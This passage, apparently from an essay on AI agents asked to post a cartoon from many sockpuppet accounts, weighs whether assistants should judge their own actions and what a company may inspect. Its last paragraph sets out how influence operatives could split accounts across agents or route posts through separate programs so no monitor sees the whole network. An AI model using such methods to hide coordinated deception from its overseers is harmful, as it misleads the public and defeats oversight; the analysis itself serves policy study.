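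Asking the user a question is more useful here than in an ordinary conversation because the agent can check the answer against what it sees. If the user says that all the accounts belong to one newspaper, the profiles should mention the newspaper. If the profiles instead describe unrelated people in three states, the agent should stop and explain why. It could still offer to post the cartoon from one account that does not misrepresent its owner.

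Someone who wants assistants to judge only content could accept this answer if assistants also had to judge their own actions. This sensible change would remove much of the disagreement with the third position when the assistant does the posting. Supporters of the two positions would still disagree about whether the company should search a user's earlier conversations.

Operatives can adapt by giving each agent only one account, or by having an agent send the cartoon to a separate program that posts it. No single agent would then see all the invented Americans. The company might still notice that one customer controlled the agents. But if the operative had the cartoon drawn in an ordinary chat and posted it by hand, only the social network could see the accounts together.
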